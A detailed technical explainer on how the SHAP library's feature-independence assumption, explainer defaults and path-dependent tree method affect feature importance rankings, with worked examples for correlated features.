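# The feature-independence assumption in the open-source SHAP library and its effect on feature importance rankings

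## What SHAP computes and where the independence assumption enters

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a method for explaining a machine-learning model's output by dividing it among the model's inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, together with an open-source Python library, shap. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, call this library the most popular software for the purpose. People use it mainly to rank inputs by importance. Every such ranking depends on a rule for what the model would predict if some inputs were unknown, and the usual rule treats the unknown inputs as independent of the known ones, although in real data they are usually related.

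A trained model is a rule that a computer has fitted to past examples. It takes a row of values describing one case and returns a prediction. Each column of the data is a feature. Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values* uses a model of apartment prices as an example. The model predicts €300,000 for a 50-square-metre apartment on the second floor, with a park nearby and a ban on cats. Its average prediction for all apartments is €310,000. SHAP divides the difference of −€10,000 among the features. One possible division is +€30,000 for the park, +€10,000 for the area, €0 for the floor and −€50,000 for the cat ban. Each of these amounts is a SHAP value, the part of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction that SHAP assigns to one feature.

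### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley devised the underlying formula in 1953 to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. Applied to a model, the formula reveals the features one at a time and attributes to each one the resulting change in the expected prediction. Because that change can depend on which features are already known, the formula averages it over every possible order of the features.

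The features known at one step form a coalition, S. The value function, v(S), is the rule for what the model predicts when only those features are known. With M features in all, the Shapley value of feature j is

φ_j = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change that feature j brings when it joins S. The first is a weight, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give its meaning: it is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S come before j. For the cat ban in the apartment example there are eight coalitions to consider. The empty one and the full set of three other features have weight 1/4 each, and the six in between have weight 1/12 each.

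*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an example with two features. A model scores the risk of a disease at 80 for people with both a fever and a cough, and at 0 for everyone else. The data is split equally among the four combinations of symptoms, so the average prediction is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, the 60-point difference from the average is divided between the two features. If only the fever is known, the expected score is 40, because half of the people with a fever also have a cough. The expected score is also 40 if only the cough is known.

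- Fever first: the score goes from 20 to 40 and then to 80, so fever earns 20 and cough earns 40.
- Cough first: cough earns 20 and fever earns 40.

Averaging over the two orders gives 30 points each. The researchers showed this model to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60 points. The most common answer was an equal split.

Shapley's formula is the only one that has all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total; two features that make the same difference to every coalition get equal shares; a feature that makes no difference to any coalition gets nothing; and the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares for each game. This uniqueness is a large part of SHAP's appeal. But the properties hold for any value function v, so the proof doesn't determine which v to use. Sarpong and Commey describe that choice as often the most consequential one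 in this kind of attribution.

### Running a model with features missing

The score of 40 for a patient with a known fever and an unknown cough was an average over people with and without a cough, not a direct output of the model. As Covert, Lundberg and Lee point out in *Explaining by Removing* (2020), most models need a value for every feature before they return anything, so an explanation method needs some way to handle the missing ones. The 26 methods they survey do this in many ways, including writing in a zero, writing in a default such as a grey pixel, blurring part of an image, and training a separate model for each set of features. Training separate models is the most literal way to remove a feature, but 20 features would require more than a million models.

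SHAP keeps the one model and averages its predictions over possible values of the absent features. The open question is which values to average over. Write x for the row to explain, x_S for its known values, and X_A for the absent features, which vary at random. The conditional value function is

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_A) | X_S = x_S ]

and the marginal value function is

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_A) ]

where f is the model and E stands for an average. The only difference is the condition after the bar. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) puts the contrast in terms of rows of data. The conditional version averages only over rows whose known features match those of the case at hand. The marginal version averages over all rows, after overwriting their known features with the values of that case. The rows that supply the absent values make up the background dataset.

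Suppose the apartment data also includes the number of rooms, and we know only that an apartment's area is 50 square metres. The conditional average then covers real apartments of that size, nearly all of which have one or two rooms. The marginal average covers every apartment in the data, with its area changed to 50 square metres and its other features kept the same. A large seven-room apartment therefore becomes a seven-room apartment of 50 square metres, and the model's predicted price for it is included in the average. Combinations like this, which rarely or never occur in the data, are called off-distribution points.

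The first function gives conditional, or "observational", SHAP values, and the second gives marginal SHAP values, called "interventional" in the library. If the features are independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others, conditioning has no effect and the two functions are equal. Sarpong and Commey note that the two functions otherwise lead to different Shapley values.

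The assumption is only that the absent features are independent of the known ones. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, observe that the marginal function preserves the relations among the absent features because it draws them jointly. If rooms and floor are both absent, their values come from the same real apartment. An older method, Quantitative Input Influence, draws each absent feature separately, so it ignores the relations among the absent features as well.

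Janzing and colleagues also give the simplest case in which the two value functions differ. Two features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always equal each other, and the model returns the first and ignores the second. For the row in which both features are 1, the value functions are as follows:

| Known features | Conditional v(S) | Marginal v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
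| Second only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ in a single entry. When the second feature is 1, the first is always 1 as well, so the conditional average is 1. The marginal average ignores this dependence and includes a row where the first feature is 0 and the second is 1, which never occurs. Averaged over the two orders in which the features can be added, conditional SHAP gives each feature 1/4, while marginal SHAP gives 1/2 to the first and 0 to the second. Both pairs add up to 1/2, the difference between the prediction and the average, so both methods pass a check that the shares sum correctly.

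Janzing and colleagues prefer the marginal version because the conditional one can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Jullum and colleagues prefer the conditional version because it accounts for how the features occur together.

### The approximation in the 2017 paper

Lundberg and Lee start on the conditional side. They define SHAP values as the Shapley values of a conditional expectation of the model, and then move away from that definition in steps. In the notation used above, the derivation goes:

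1. v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]. This is the definition.
2. The same quantity, written as an average over the absent features given the known ones.
3. v(S) ≈ E[ f(x_S, X_A) ]. The label beside this line is "assume feature independence".
4. v(S) ≈ f(x_S, E[X_A]). The label is "assume model linearity".

The independence assumption enters between the second line and the third, where the sign changes from "equals" to "approximately equals." From the third line on, the absent values come from their overall distribution instead of their distribution given the known values, so the conditional value function becomes the marginal one.

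The fourth line is a further shortcut that replaces an average of many predictions with one prediction for an average row. The two are equal for a linear model but can differ widely for others. For example, if a model squares a feature that is −1 half the time and 1 the other half, its average prediction is 1, but its prediction at the average is 0. The fourth line is optional, and Kernel SHAP, the paper's general-purpose method, can stop at the third. Deep SHAP, the variant for neural networks, builds on a method that the paper interprets as assuming both independence and linearity.

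Lundberg and Lee call feature independence and model linearity "two optional assumptions simplifying the computation". They do not argue that features are independent in practice, or that the marginal function gives a better account of importance. They cite four earlier methods that made the same independence assumption, and their conclusion lists estimation methods "that make fewer assumptions" among the promising next steps. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the assumption as implicit, although Lundberg and Lee state it next to the equation. Still, people who learn SHAP through the library rather than the derivation can easily miss it.

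The marginal function is much simpler to compute than the conditional one. The conditional function needs the distribution of the absent features given the present ones for every possible coalition, and these distributions have to be estimated. Looking up matching rows soon fails, because with several continuous features the only row that matches the case may be the case itself. The marginal function needs only a sample of rows in which some columns can be overwritten. Jullum and colleagues attribute its continued popularity to this simpler computation and to the convenience of the shap library. Not every explainer in the library makes this simplification, however.

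For linear models the simplification leads to a formula that fits on one line. If the model multiplies feature j by a weight w_j, then under independence

φ_j = w_j (x_j − E[x_j])

so the SHAP value is the weight times the feature's distance from its mean. Aas, Jullum and Løland prove this in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) for conditional SHAP values with independent features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, add that marginal SHAP gives the same answer whether or not the features are independent. No correlation between features appears anywhere in the formula.

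For any model, a larger background dataset or a longer run reduces the random error in marginal SHAP values, but the estimates still converge to the exact marginal values. If the features are dependent and the user wants conditional values, extra computing time does not remove the difference between the two.

### From single predictions to an importance ranking

Everything so far concerns one prediction. For a ranking, the analyst computes SHAP values for many rows and arranges them in a table, with one line per row of data and one column per feature. SLDS LMU's *Global SHAP*, a set of lecture slides from Munich, gives the usual summary of each column:

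I_j = (1/n) Σ |φ_j(i)|

where n is the number of rows and φ_j(i) is the SHAP value of feature j for row i. The importance of a feature is thus the mean of its absolute SHAP values, and the documentation for SHAP's *bar plot* confirms that the library's global importance chart uses this mean. Lundberg and colleagues sorted features by the sum instead, which yields the same order.

The fever and cough model shows why the absolute value matters. Applying the Shapley formula to all four groups of patients gives:

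| Patient | Prediction | SHAP value of fever | SHAP value of cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 80 | +30 | +30 |
| Fever only | 0 | +10 | −30 |
| Cough only | 0 | −30 | +10 |
| Neither | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The plain average of either column is zero, which would make both symptoms look irrelevant. The average of the absolute values is 20 for each, so they tie in importance.

The mean also drops the direction of an effect and does not distinguish a feature that matters a little to everyone from one that matters a great deal to a few. For example, in a mortality model that Lundberg and colleagues fitted to US health survey data, systolic blood pressure had a large effect only for the minority of people in whom it was high. The choice of value function affects every number in the table, and averaging over rows does not remove that effect. Two rankings of the same model on the same data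 can therefore differ because one used the conditional function and the other the marginal.

### Dependence is not interaction

Dependence between features in the data and interaction between features in the model affect different parts of the SHAP calculation, though people often confuse the two.

Dependence is a statistical relation between features, and it exists in the data before anyone trains a model. In the census data that the library's documentation uses, one column records a person's relationship within the household and another records their marital status. Someone listed as a husband is married, so you can largely infer the second column from the first. Correlation is the linear kind of dependence, so features with zero correlation can still be dependent. For example, a feature distributed symmetrically around zero has no correlation with its own square, although it determines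 the square completely.

A model contains an interaction when the effect of one feature on its prediction varies with the value of another. In the mortality model, high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for the young than for the old. A model could behave this way even if blood pressure and age were unrelated in the population.

Dependence and interaction can each occur without the other. Fever and cough interact in the disease model, since neither raises the score alone, yet they are independent in its data. In the example from Janzing and colleagues, the two features are perfectly dependent but do not interact, because the model uses only one of them. Dependence affects which values should replace the absent features, and therefore the choice of v, while interaction affects whether a feature's contribution changes with the coalition it joins.

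According to a caption in the 2017 paper, the order in which features are added matters when the model is non-linear or the features are dependent. This is right for conditional SHAP. In Janzing's example, the feature that the model ignores gets 1/2 if it is added first and zero if it is added second. With marginal SHAP it gets zero in either order, because the calculation ignores dependence between features and only interaction can make the order matter. Non-linearity without interaction is not enough. For example, a model that adds the square of a person's age to their income is non-linear, but the marginal contribution of age is the same whether or not income is already known.

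## Finding out which assumption a SHAP call has made

A SHAP calculation often takes two lines of code, one to build an explainer for a trained model and one to apply it to some rows of data. The user doesn't have to specify an independence assumption in either line. The assumption depends on the kind of explainer, on whether the user supplied a background dataset, and in a few cases on the masker, the library object that replaces absent features with other values. For a model made of decision trees, omitting the background dataset is enough to change the value function.

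### The defaults, explainer by explainer

SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date version 0.52.0 of the library to 28 May 2026. The notes that SHAP published with the next pre-release, 0.53.0rc0, list no change to the defaults. For ordinary tables of data they are:

| Explainer | With a background dataset | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer (general) | Marginal | Path-dependent for tree models; other models need a dataset |
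| KernelExplainer | Marginal | Does not run |
| PermutationExplainer | Marginal | Does not run |
| LinearExplainer | Marginal, or conditional if the user wraps the data in an Impute masker | Does not run |
| TreeExplainer | Marginal, unless the user asks for path-dependent | Path-dependent |

KernelExplainer and PermutationExplainer work with any model because they only need its predictions. KernelExplainer runs the model on many coalitions of features and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients are the SHAP values. It requires a background dataset, according to a listing of the library's interface by the software company Tessl. PermutationExplainer adds the features one at a time in several random orders and averages the changes in the prediction. LinearExplainer and TreeExplainer are faster because each uses the structure of one type of model.

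The general Explainer chooses among these methods. In an older copy of SHAP's *_explainer.py*, it first tries the linear method, then the tree method, then one for additive models. If none fits, it goes through every coalition when there are at most 10 features and uses the permutation method when there are more. KernelExplainer is not an option, so it runs only when a user calls it by name.

The assumption also depends on whether the user passes a tree model itself or only its predict function. The library can read the branches of a tree model, but it can't do so from the predict function alone, so in that case it needs a background dataset and returns marginal values.

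### What happens to a plain table of data

Most users never create a masker. They pass a table of background rows, and code in the same source file wraps it in a masker called Independent, or in a Partition masker if the user has selected the "partition" algorithm. The specialised explainers that call this code handle tables the same way. SHAP's current documentation still describes a background table as a shortcut for the standard masking, and the release notes from 0.44.0 to 0.52.0 list no change to this step.

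Despite its name, the Independent masker draws the absent features jointly, as the marginal value function does. It makes one altered copy of the case for each background row and takes all the absent values in that copy from that row. Suppose the case is an apartment of 50 square metres with two rooms and one bathroom, and only its area is known:

| Background row (area, rooms, bathrooms) | Row that goes into the model |
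|---|---|
| 40 m², 1, 1 | 50 m², 1, 1 |
| 95 m², 3, 2 | 50 m², 3, 2 |
| 180 m², 7, 3 | 50 m², 7, 3 |

Rooms and bathrooms still match in every row, and only their link with the area is gone.

The pairing lasts only while both features are absent. Once the number of rooms is also known, every row has two rooms, so the last row combines two rooms with three bathrooms. The full calculation separates each pair of features in some coalitions.

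The source code of shapiq, a separate Python package for Shapley values, has a setting, on by default, that copies whole background rows. With the setting off, shapiq shuffles each column separately, which could produce an apartment with seven rooms and one bathroom even when both features are absent.

#### The limit of 100 rows

By default, an Independent masker keeps at most 100 background rows. If a user passes more, SHAP randomly samples 100 of them and measures the SHAP values against that sample.

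This sampling error can matter for single predictions. In the apartment example of the previous section, SHAP divided a difference of €10,000. If the model's predictions have a standard deviation of €80,000, the average prediction over 100 random rows typically differs from the average over all rows by about €8,000. An importance ranking averages over many explained rows, but they all share the same background sample, so explaining more rows does not remove this error.

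In *improve transparency concerning background samples*, the developer CloseChoice (2024) proposed a visible warning when SHAP samples the background data. Another participant objected that most users would see the warning, because sampling takes place on most runs. Version 0.52.0 writes a message at the "info" level, which Python does not display by default. CloseChoice suggests building the masker by hand with a higher limit, as in `maskers.Independent(X, max_samples=1000)`. One user in that discussion reported that TreeExplainer still cut the data to 100 rows, so it is worth counting the rows the explainer holds.

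LinearExplainer needs only the mean of each feature to compute marginal values. In an older copy of SHAP's *_linear.py*, it takes the mean from the masker's rows, at most 100 by default. A user can avoid this sampling by passing the mean and covariance of the full dataset instead of the table.

#### Partition and Impute

Partition fills in absent values from background rows in the same way and has the same limit of 100. It also groups the features, by correlation unless the user chooses another measure, which limits the coalitions used in the calculation. The results are called Owen values. Grouping by correlation does not make Owen values conditional. SHAP's documentation for LinearExplainer lists Partition alongside Independent as a masker that breaks the dependence between features.

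Impute is the exception because, according to SHAP, it estimates the absent values from the known ones. With this masker, LinearExplainer returns conditional SHAP values. The calculation is manageable because a linear model's average prediction depends only on the average of each absent feature. The code estimates those averages from the covariances between features. By default, it samples 1,000 orders in which to add the features.

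Take two features with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and a model that returns the first and ignores the second. For a row in which both equal 1, the masker decides the result:

- Independent gives 1 to the first feature and 0 to the second.
- Impute gives 0.6 to the first and 0.4 to the second, because knowing the second raises the expected value of the first from 0 to 0.8.

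Older scripts made this choice with the `feature_perturbation` option, which could be "interventional" or "correlation_dependent". LinearExplainer still accepts the option, but the documentation advises choosing a masker instead. Scripts from before version 0.45.0 may use an even older name, `feature_dependence`, which that version removed.

Impute is not a dependable way to get conditional values from other explainers. TreeExplainer accepts only an Independent masker and raises an error for any other kind. The documentation also gives no indication that Impute works with KernelExplainer or PermutationExplainer. It lists methods for creating, saving and loading the masker but doesn't describe using it with nonlinear models. Anyone who tries it should first test it on a case with a known answer, such as the one above.

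### TreeExplainer's automatic setting

TreeExplainer also has a `feature_perturbation` option, which has defaulted to "auto" since version 0.47.0 (March 2025). According to SHAP's documentation, this setting uses the marginal method if a background dataset is provided and the path-dependent method otherwise. So `shap.TreeExplainer(model, X)` and `shap.TreeExplainer(model)` can rank the same model's features differently.

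Papers often describe the default less exactly. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) says that recent releases "default to the marginal (interventional) value function", which is true only of calls that include background data. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) correctly said of earlier versions that the marginal method is the default whenever the user provides a reference dataset. Before 0.47.0 the nominal default was "interventional", but the explainer switched to the path-dependent method if it had no data, so the new name mostly made existing behaviour explicit.

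A user who requests "interventional" but forgets the background data receives path-dependent values. According to the documentation, a future version will raise an error in this case. A user can also supply background data and set the option to "tree_path_dependent", so a dataset in the code does not prove that the values are marginal.

#### How the two tree methods fill in absent features

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and each end point, or leaf, holds a prediction. Common tree models, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees, combine the outputs of many trees.

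The path-dependent method starts at the top of each tree and works down through its questions. If a question is about a known feature, the method takes the branch that the case belongs to. If the feature is absent, it takes both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went down it. The trained model already stores the row counts for each branch, so the method needs no further data.

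The marginal method fills in absent features from background rows, as the Independent masker does. Laberge and Pequignot describe it as a set of comparisons with single rows. Each comparison takes the difference between the model's prediction for the case and its prediction for one background row, and divides it among the features. A feature's marginal SHAP value is its average share over all background rows.

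### A tree that treats two equivalent features differently

A small example shows why the path-dependent method needs separate treatment. Of 100 training rows with two features, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, the counts are:

| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | 45 | 5 |
| x1 = 1 | 5 | 45 |

The model is a single tree that returns 10 when x1 and x2 are both 1, and 0 otherwise. It splits on x1 first, and splits on x2 only if x1 is 1. The two features are interchangeable in this rule and have the same distribution in the data, so swapping their names would change only the order of the splits.

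For the row (1,1), the prediction is 10 and the average is 4.5, which leaves 5.5 to divide. With all 100 rows as the background dataset, the three methods give:

| | Marginal | Conditional | Path-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected prediction, nothing known | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Only x1 known | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Only x2 known | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Both known | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| SHAP value of x1 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 4.75 |
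| SHAP value of x2 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 0.75 |

When only x1 is known, the path-dependent method follows the right branch to the split on x2. Only the 50 rows with x1 = 1 reached that split in training, and 45 of them have x2 = 1. The expected prediction is 45/50 × 10 = 9, which matches the conditional value because the branch counts reflect the dependence between the features.

When only x2 is known, the method starts at the split on x1, where half of the 100 training rows went each way. It weights the two branches equally, even though x2 = 1 makes x1 = 1 much more likely. It returns 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 10 = 5, which is the marginal value.

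So only x1 gets credit for what it reveals about the other feature. If the tree split on x2 first, the two SHAP values would swap, although every prediction would stay the same.

Averaging the comparisons with individual rows gives the same marginal result. For each of the 45 rows at (0,0), the two features split the difference of 10 equally. For each of the 5 rows at (0,1), x1 gets all 10, and for each of the 5 rows at (1,0), x2 does. The 45 rows at (1,1) have no difference to divide. The average for each feature is (45 × 5 + 5 × 10) / 100 = 2.75.

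Marginal and conditional SHAP give the same values for the row (1,1) because both treat the two features alike and must divide the same total of 5.5. They can differ on other rows. For (1,0), marginal SHAP assigns 0.25 to x1 and −4.75 to x2, while conditional SHAP assigns 2.25 and −6.75.

The split order also affects the importance ranking. Averaging absolute SHAP values over the 100 rows gives x1 and x2 equal importance under the marginal method (2.5 each) and the conditional method (2.7 each). The path-dependent method gives 3.5 to x1 and 1.7 to x2, so a reader would conclude that x1 matters about twice as much.

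#### The same flaw in running code and in proofs

The notebook *Exact explainers* uses the SHAP library to reproduce the problem. Its 1,000 rows have a similar pattern of dependence, and the outcome rises by 50 for each feature that equals 1. The notebook trains two trees, changing only the random seed. One splits on the first feature at the top and the other on the second, but their predictions are identical. For the row (1,1), the path-dependent values are 32.5 and 17.5 for one tree and 17.5 and 32.5 for the other. With an Independent masker and all the rows as background, the values are 25 and 25 for both trees. The fitted rule contains no interaction, so feature dependence and split order are enough to cause the difference in the path-dependent values.

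*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that the path-dependent method violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two models with equal outputs for every input get equal attributions. Marginal and conditional SHAP values meet this requirement because they depend only on the model's predictions and the data. The paper gives an example of two trees that compute the same function and are almost indistinguishable by the usual measures of split quality. For every input in one region, the path-dependent method ranks the two features differently in each tree. In a similar example from *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), the method gives the same feature a positive value in one tree and a negative value in the other.

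Researchers disagree about what the path-dependent method gets wrong. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) takes the marginal value as the target and criticizes the method because its branch counts bring feature dependence into the result. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) takes the conditional value as the target and criticizes the method for implicitly assuming independence. Both criticisms apply to the example, where the method's value of 9 for x1 alone differs from the marginal answer and its value of 5 for x2 alone differs from the conditional one.

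Treating the path-dependent method as the library's conditional option for trees is therefore misleading. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) states more carefully that the method reflects the conditional distribution "as represented inside the fitted trees". That representation is incomplete, because a tree records how often x2 equals 1 among rows with x1 = 1 only if it splits on x1 before x2.

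The size of the problem varies with the model. The two tree methods can agree even when features are correlated, although Sarpong and Commey write that they always differ in that case. If every tree has only one split, no tree can combine two features, and the methods agree when the background dataset is the training data. In a model with deeper trees, some may split on x1 first and others on x2, so that their errors partly cancel. But the balance may be uneven, particularly if one feature is slightly better for the first split and most trees start with it.

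### Why the library draws absent values without regard to the known ones

The marginal method needs no model of the data. Users of a conditional method must choose how to estimate the distributions of the absent features, and errors in those estimates become errors in the SHAP values. The marginal method is therefore more practical for a library used with many kinds of models and data.

Speed is a related reason for assuming independence. For a model with 20 features, adding the features one at a time in a single order involves 21 coalitions, from no known features to all 20. With 100 background rows, that takes about 2,100 predictions to explain one case, and the permutation method averages over several orders. Conditional estimation would add to that computation. According to SHAP's documentation for LinearExplainer, accounting for correlations "can be computationally challenging" even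 for linear models.

For tree models, however, the path-dependent method is faster. Sarpong and Commey give its running time as proportional to T × L × D², for T trees with L leaves each and a depth of D. With 500 trees, 32 leaves and a depth of 5, that is about 400,000 basic steps per case. The marginal tree method's running time grows in proportion to the number of rows in the background dataset, and the documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000 rows. Speed can therefore explain why the library uses marginal values rather than conditional ones, but not why it uses them rather than path-dependent ones when a tree model comes with background data.

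TreeExplainer's "interventional" setting returns ordinary marginal SHAP values, and the user supplies no causal information beyond the model and the background rows. The documentation cites a causal reason for this approach, the argument by Janzing and colleagues that setting a model's inputs is an intervention, which leaves the distribution of the other inputs unchanged. It says that the setting handles dependencies between features "according to the rules dictated by causal inference". A user could misread this to mean that the SHAP values account for correlation, or that the library has learned which features cause which.

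### Checking an explainer or a finished ranking

A user who has the explainer object can check its attributes. In TreeExplainer and LinearExplainer, `feature_perturbation` holds the method. If TreeExplainer's `data` attribute is empty, the explainer had no background rows and the values are path-dependent. If it holds rows, their number shows whether the library has cut the dataset to 100. For PermutationExplainer, the type of the `masker` attribute shows which assumption the call made.

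A reader who has only the script can first check whether it passes a second argument to TreeExplainer or the general Explainer, and then whether the call that computes the values turns on TreeExplainer's `approximate` option. That option uses an older method, by Saabas, that considers only one order of the features. The results are not Shapley values under any of the three value functions, and *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* finds that the method also fails implementation invariance.

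A finished chart offers fewer clues, but its units can help. By default, TreeExplainer explains a two-class XGBoost model in log-odds, a transformed scale for probabilities. It can explain the probability itself only with the "interventional" setting, so SHAP values produced with its probability option are marginal. Values in log-odds can come from either method.

A useful check for a tree model is to compute the ranking twice, once with background data and once without. If the order of the features changes, the ranking depends on that choice, and anyone who publishes it needs to state which option they used. The library's built-in check of the sum does not help distinguish the assumptions, since all three pairs of values in the tree example add up to 5.5.

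A complete description fits on one line, such as "shap 0.52.0, TreeExplainer, interventional, 1,000 background rows drawn at random from the training data." Another analyst who has the model and those rows can then reproduce the ranking. Readers can't tell from "We used SHAP" alone which value function the analysis used.

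## Working out how correlated features change a ranking

For a linear model, it's possible to work out on paper what correlated features do to a SHAP ranking. The examples here use a model with three features,

f = b1·x1 + b2·x2 + b3·x3

where b1, b2 and b3 are the coefficients. Each feature follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between x1 and x2 is 0.9, and x3 is independent of both. Depending on the coefficients, the correlation can produce a surprising order in the conditional ranking, in the marginal ranking or in both.

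### The two formulas

For linear models, the marginal formula multiplies each coefficient by the feature's distance from its mean. All the means here are 0, so φ1 = b1·x1, φ2 = b2·x2 and φ3 = b3·x3.

For conditional SHAP, the expected value of x2 for a given x1 is ρ·x1, where ρ is the correlation between the two standard normal features, and the reverse holds too. The expected contribution of the pair is therefore:

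| Known features | Expected value of b1·x1 + b2·x2 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| x1 only | b1·x1 + ρ·b2·x1 |
| x2 only | b2·x2 + ρ·b1·x2 |
| Both | b1·x1 + b2·x2 |

The third feature adds b3·x3 whenever it is known and has no effect on these rows. If x1 comes before x2, it earns the second row minus the first, which is b1·x1 + ρ·b2·x1. If it comes after x2, it earns the fourth row minus the third, which is b1·x1 − ρ·b1·x2. The average of the two is the formula in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, and the same steps give its mirror image for x2:

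φ1 = b1·x1 + (ρ/2)(b2·x1 − b1·x2)

φ2 = b2·x2 + (ρ/2)(b1·x2 − b2·x1)

The first term of each expression is the feature's marginal SHAP value. The second terms are equal and opposite, so conditional SHAP transfers credit between the two correlated features. The two features' SHAP values sum to b1·x1 + b2·x2 under both methods.

Chen and colleagues simulated this with coefficients of 2 and 3 on a correlated pair and a row in which every feature equals 1. Marginal SHAP gives the pair values of 2 and 3. With a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives 2.45 and 2.55, which are nearly equal. They also found that higher correlations made sampled estimates of the conditional values converge more slowly.

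With more than two correlated features, the formula becomes a matrix expression. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) prove the general version for linear models with normally distributed features in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*. Each conditional SHAP value depends on every feature's value, whereas a marginal SHAP value depends only on its own feature's value. Most of the calculation doesn't involve the row being explained, so the library estimates one matrix in advance and reuses it for every row, according to SHAP's *Math behind LinearExplainer with correlation feature perturbation*. This calculation also assumes normally distributed features, so LinearExplainer with an Impute masker should approximately reproduce the conditional figures below.

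A ranking is based on the mean absolute value of each formula over many rows. Every SHAP value here is a weighted sum of normal features, so it is normal too, and its mean absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The standard deviation of a·x1 + c·x2 is √(a² + c² + 2acρ).

### Case 1: a feature that the model does not use

The model f = x1 + 0.4·x3 ignores x2. The conditional SHAP values of x1 and x2 are φ1 = x1 − 0.45·x2 and φ2 = 0.45·x2. Since φ1 has a variance of 1 + 0.2025 − 0.81 = 0.3925, its standard deviation is 0.63 and its mean absolute value is 0.80 × 0.63 = 0.50.

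| Mean absolute SHAP value | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.80 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Conditional | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

The conditional ranking puts x2, which the model never uses, above x3, which it does use. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* explains why this is consistent with the rule that a feature that makes no difference gets zero attribution. The rule applies to the value function, and learning x2 changes the expected prediction.

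The unused feature, x2, gets 0.45 here (ρ/2 times the coefficient of x1), so it outranks any independent feature with a coefficient below 0.45. If the coefficient of x3 were 0.5, x3 would come second in both rankings. x2 can't overtake x1 in this ranking, and the two tie only at a correlation of 1.

For individual rows, however, the unused feature often ranks first. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) computed SHAP values for 500 simulated rows, using a model that returns x1 and a correlation of 0.85 between x1 and x2. Conditional SHAP gave the unused x2 the larger value in more than 30% of rows, while marginal SHAP never did. This follows from the formula, which gives x2 more credit whenever x1 lies between 0 and ρ·x2. That happens in about 32% of rows at a correlation of 0.85 and 36% at 0.9.

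The same researchers also ran a test on data about 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. They added two columns that mostly copied race, and built a classifier that used only race for realistic rows and used the copies only for unrealistic ones. Conditional SHAP is meant to leave out unrealistic rows, but one of the copies still ranked first more often than race in their estimated conditional values.

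Chen and colleagues found a milder version in US health survey data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They then computed SHAP values for those four features and for body mass index, which was not an input to the model. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index a value of zero, while conditional SHAP gave it some of the credit and reduced the shares of the other features. Giving credit to an unused feature can be a mistake or useful information, depending on the purpose of the ranking.

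Conditional SHAP does not always rank the most informative feature first, either. In *WeightedSHAP*, Kwon and Zou (2022) call one feature more influential than another for a given row if knowing it alone brings the expected prediction closer to the model's actual prediction. They studied the models 1.5·x1 + x2 and 0.5·x1 + x2, each with feature correlations of 0.2 and 0.6. In all four cases, conditional SHAP ranked the less influential feature first for some rows, and the region where this happened grew with the correlation.

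One such row for the first model, at a correlation of 0.6, is x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −1. The model predicts −0.25. The expected prediction is 1.05 given only x1 and −1.9 given only x2, so the estimate from x2 is further from the actual prediction. Yet x2 ranks first, because its conditional SHAP value of −1.6 is larger in magnitude than the 1.35 for x1.

### Case 2: two effects that nearly cancel

The second model is f = x1 − x2 + 0.8·x3. Suppose x1 is a person's income this year and x2 is their income last year, both on a standardised scale. The model then depends on the change in income, which is small for most people.

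| Mean absolute SHAP value | x1 | x2 | x3 | x1 and x2 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Conditional | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The last column adds the two SHAP values in each row of data before taking the absolute value. It is the same under both methods because the transfer cancels out.

The marginal ranking puts the two incomes first, although together they move the prediction much less than x3 does. For someone whose income was 2 in both years, marginal SHAP gives +2 to this year's income and −2 to last year's. These add up to zero, but the ranking uses each feature's mean absolute SHAP value, so both features look important. Conditional SHAP gives +0.2 and −0.2 for the same person.

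The large marginal values come from off-distribution points. When only this year's income is known, the marginal method combines it with last year's incomes from the whole population, so a person with a high, steady income appears to have had a large rise. The conditional method uses values for last year's income that are likely given this year's. Those are also high, so the calculated change is small.

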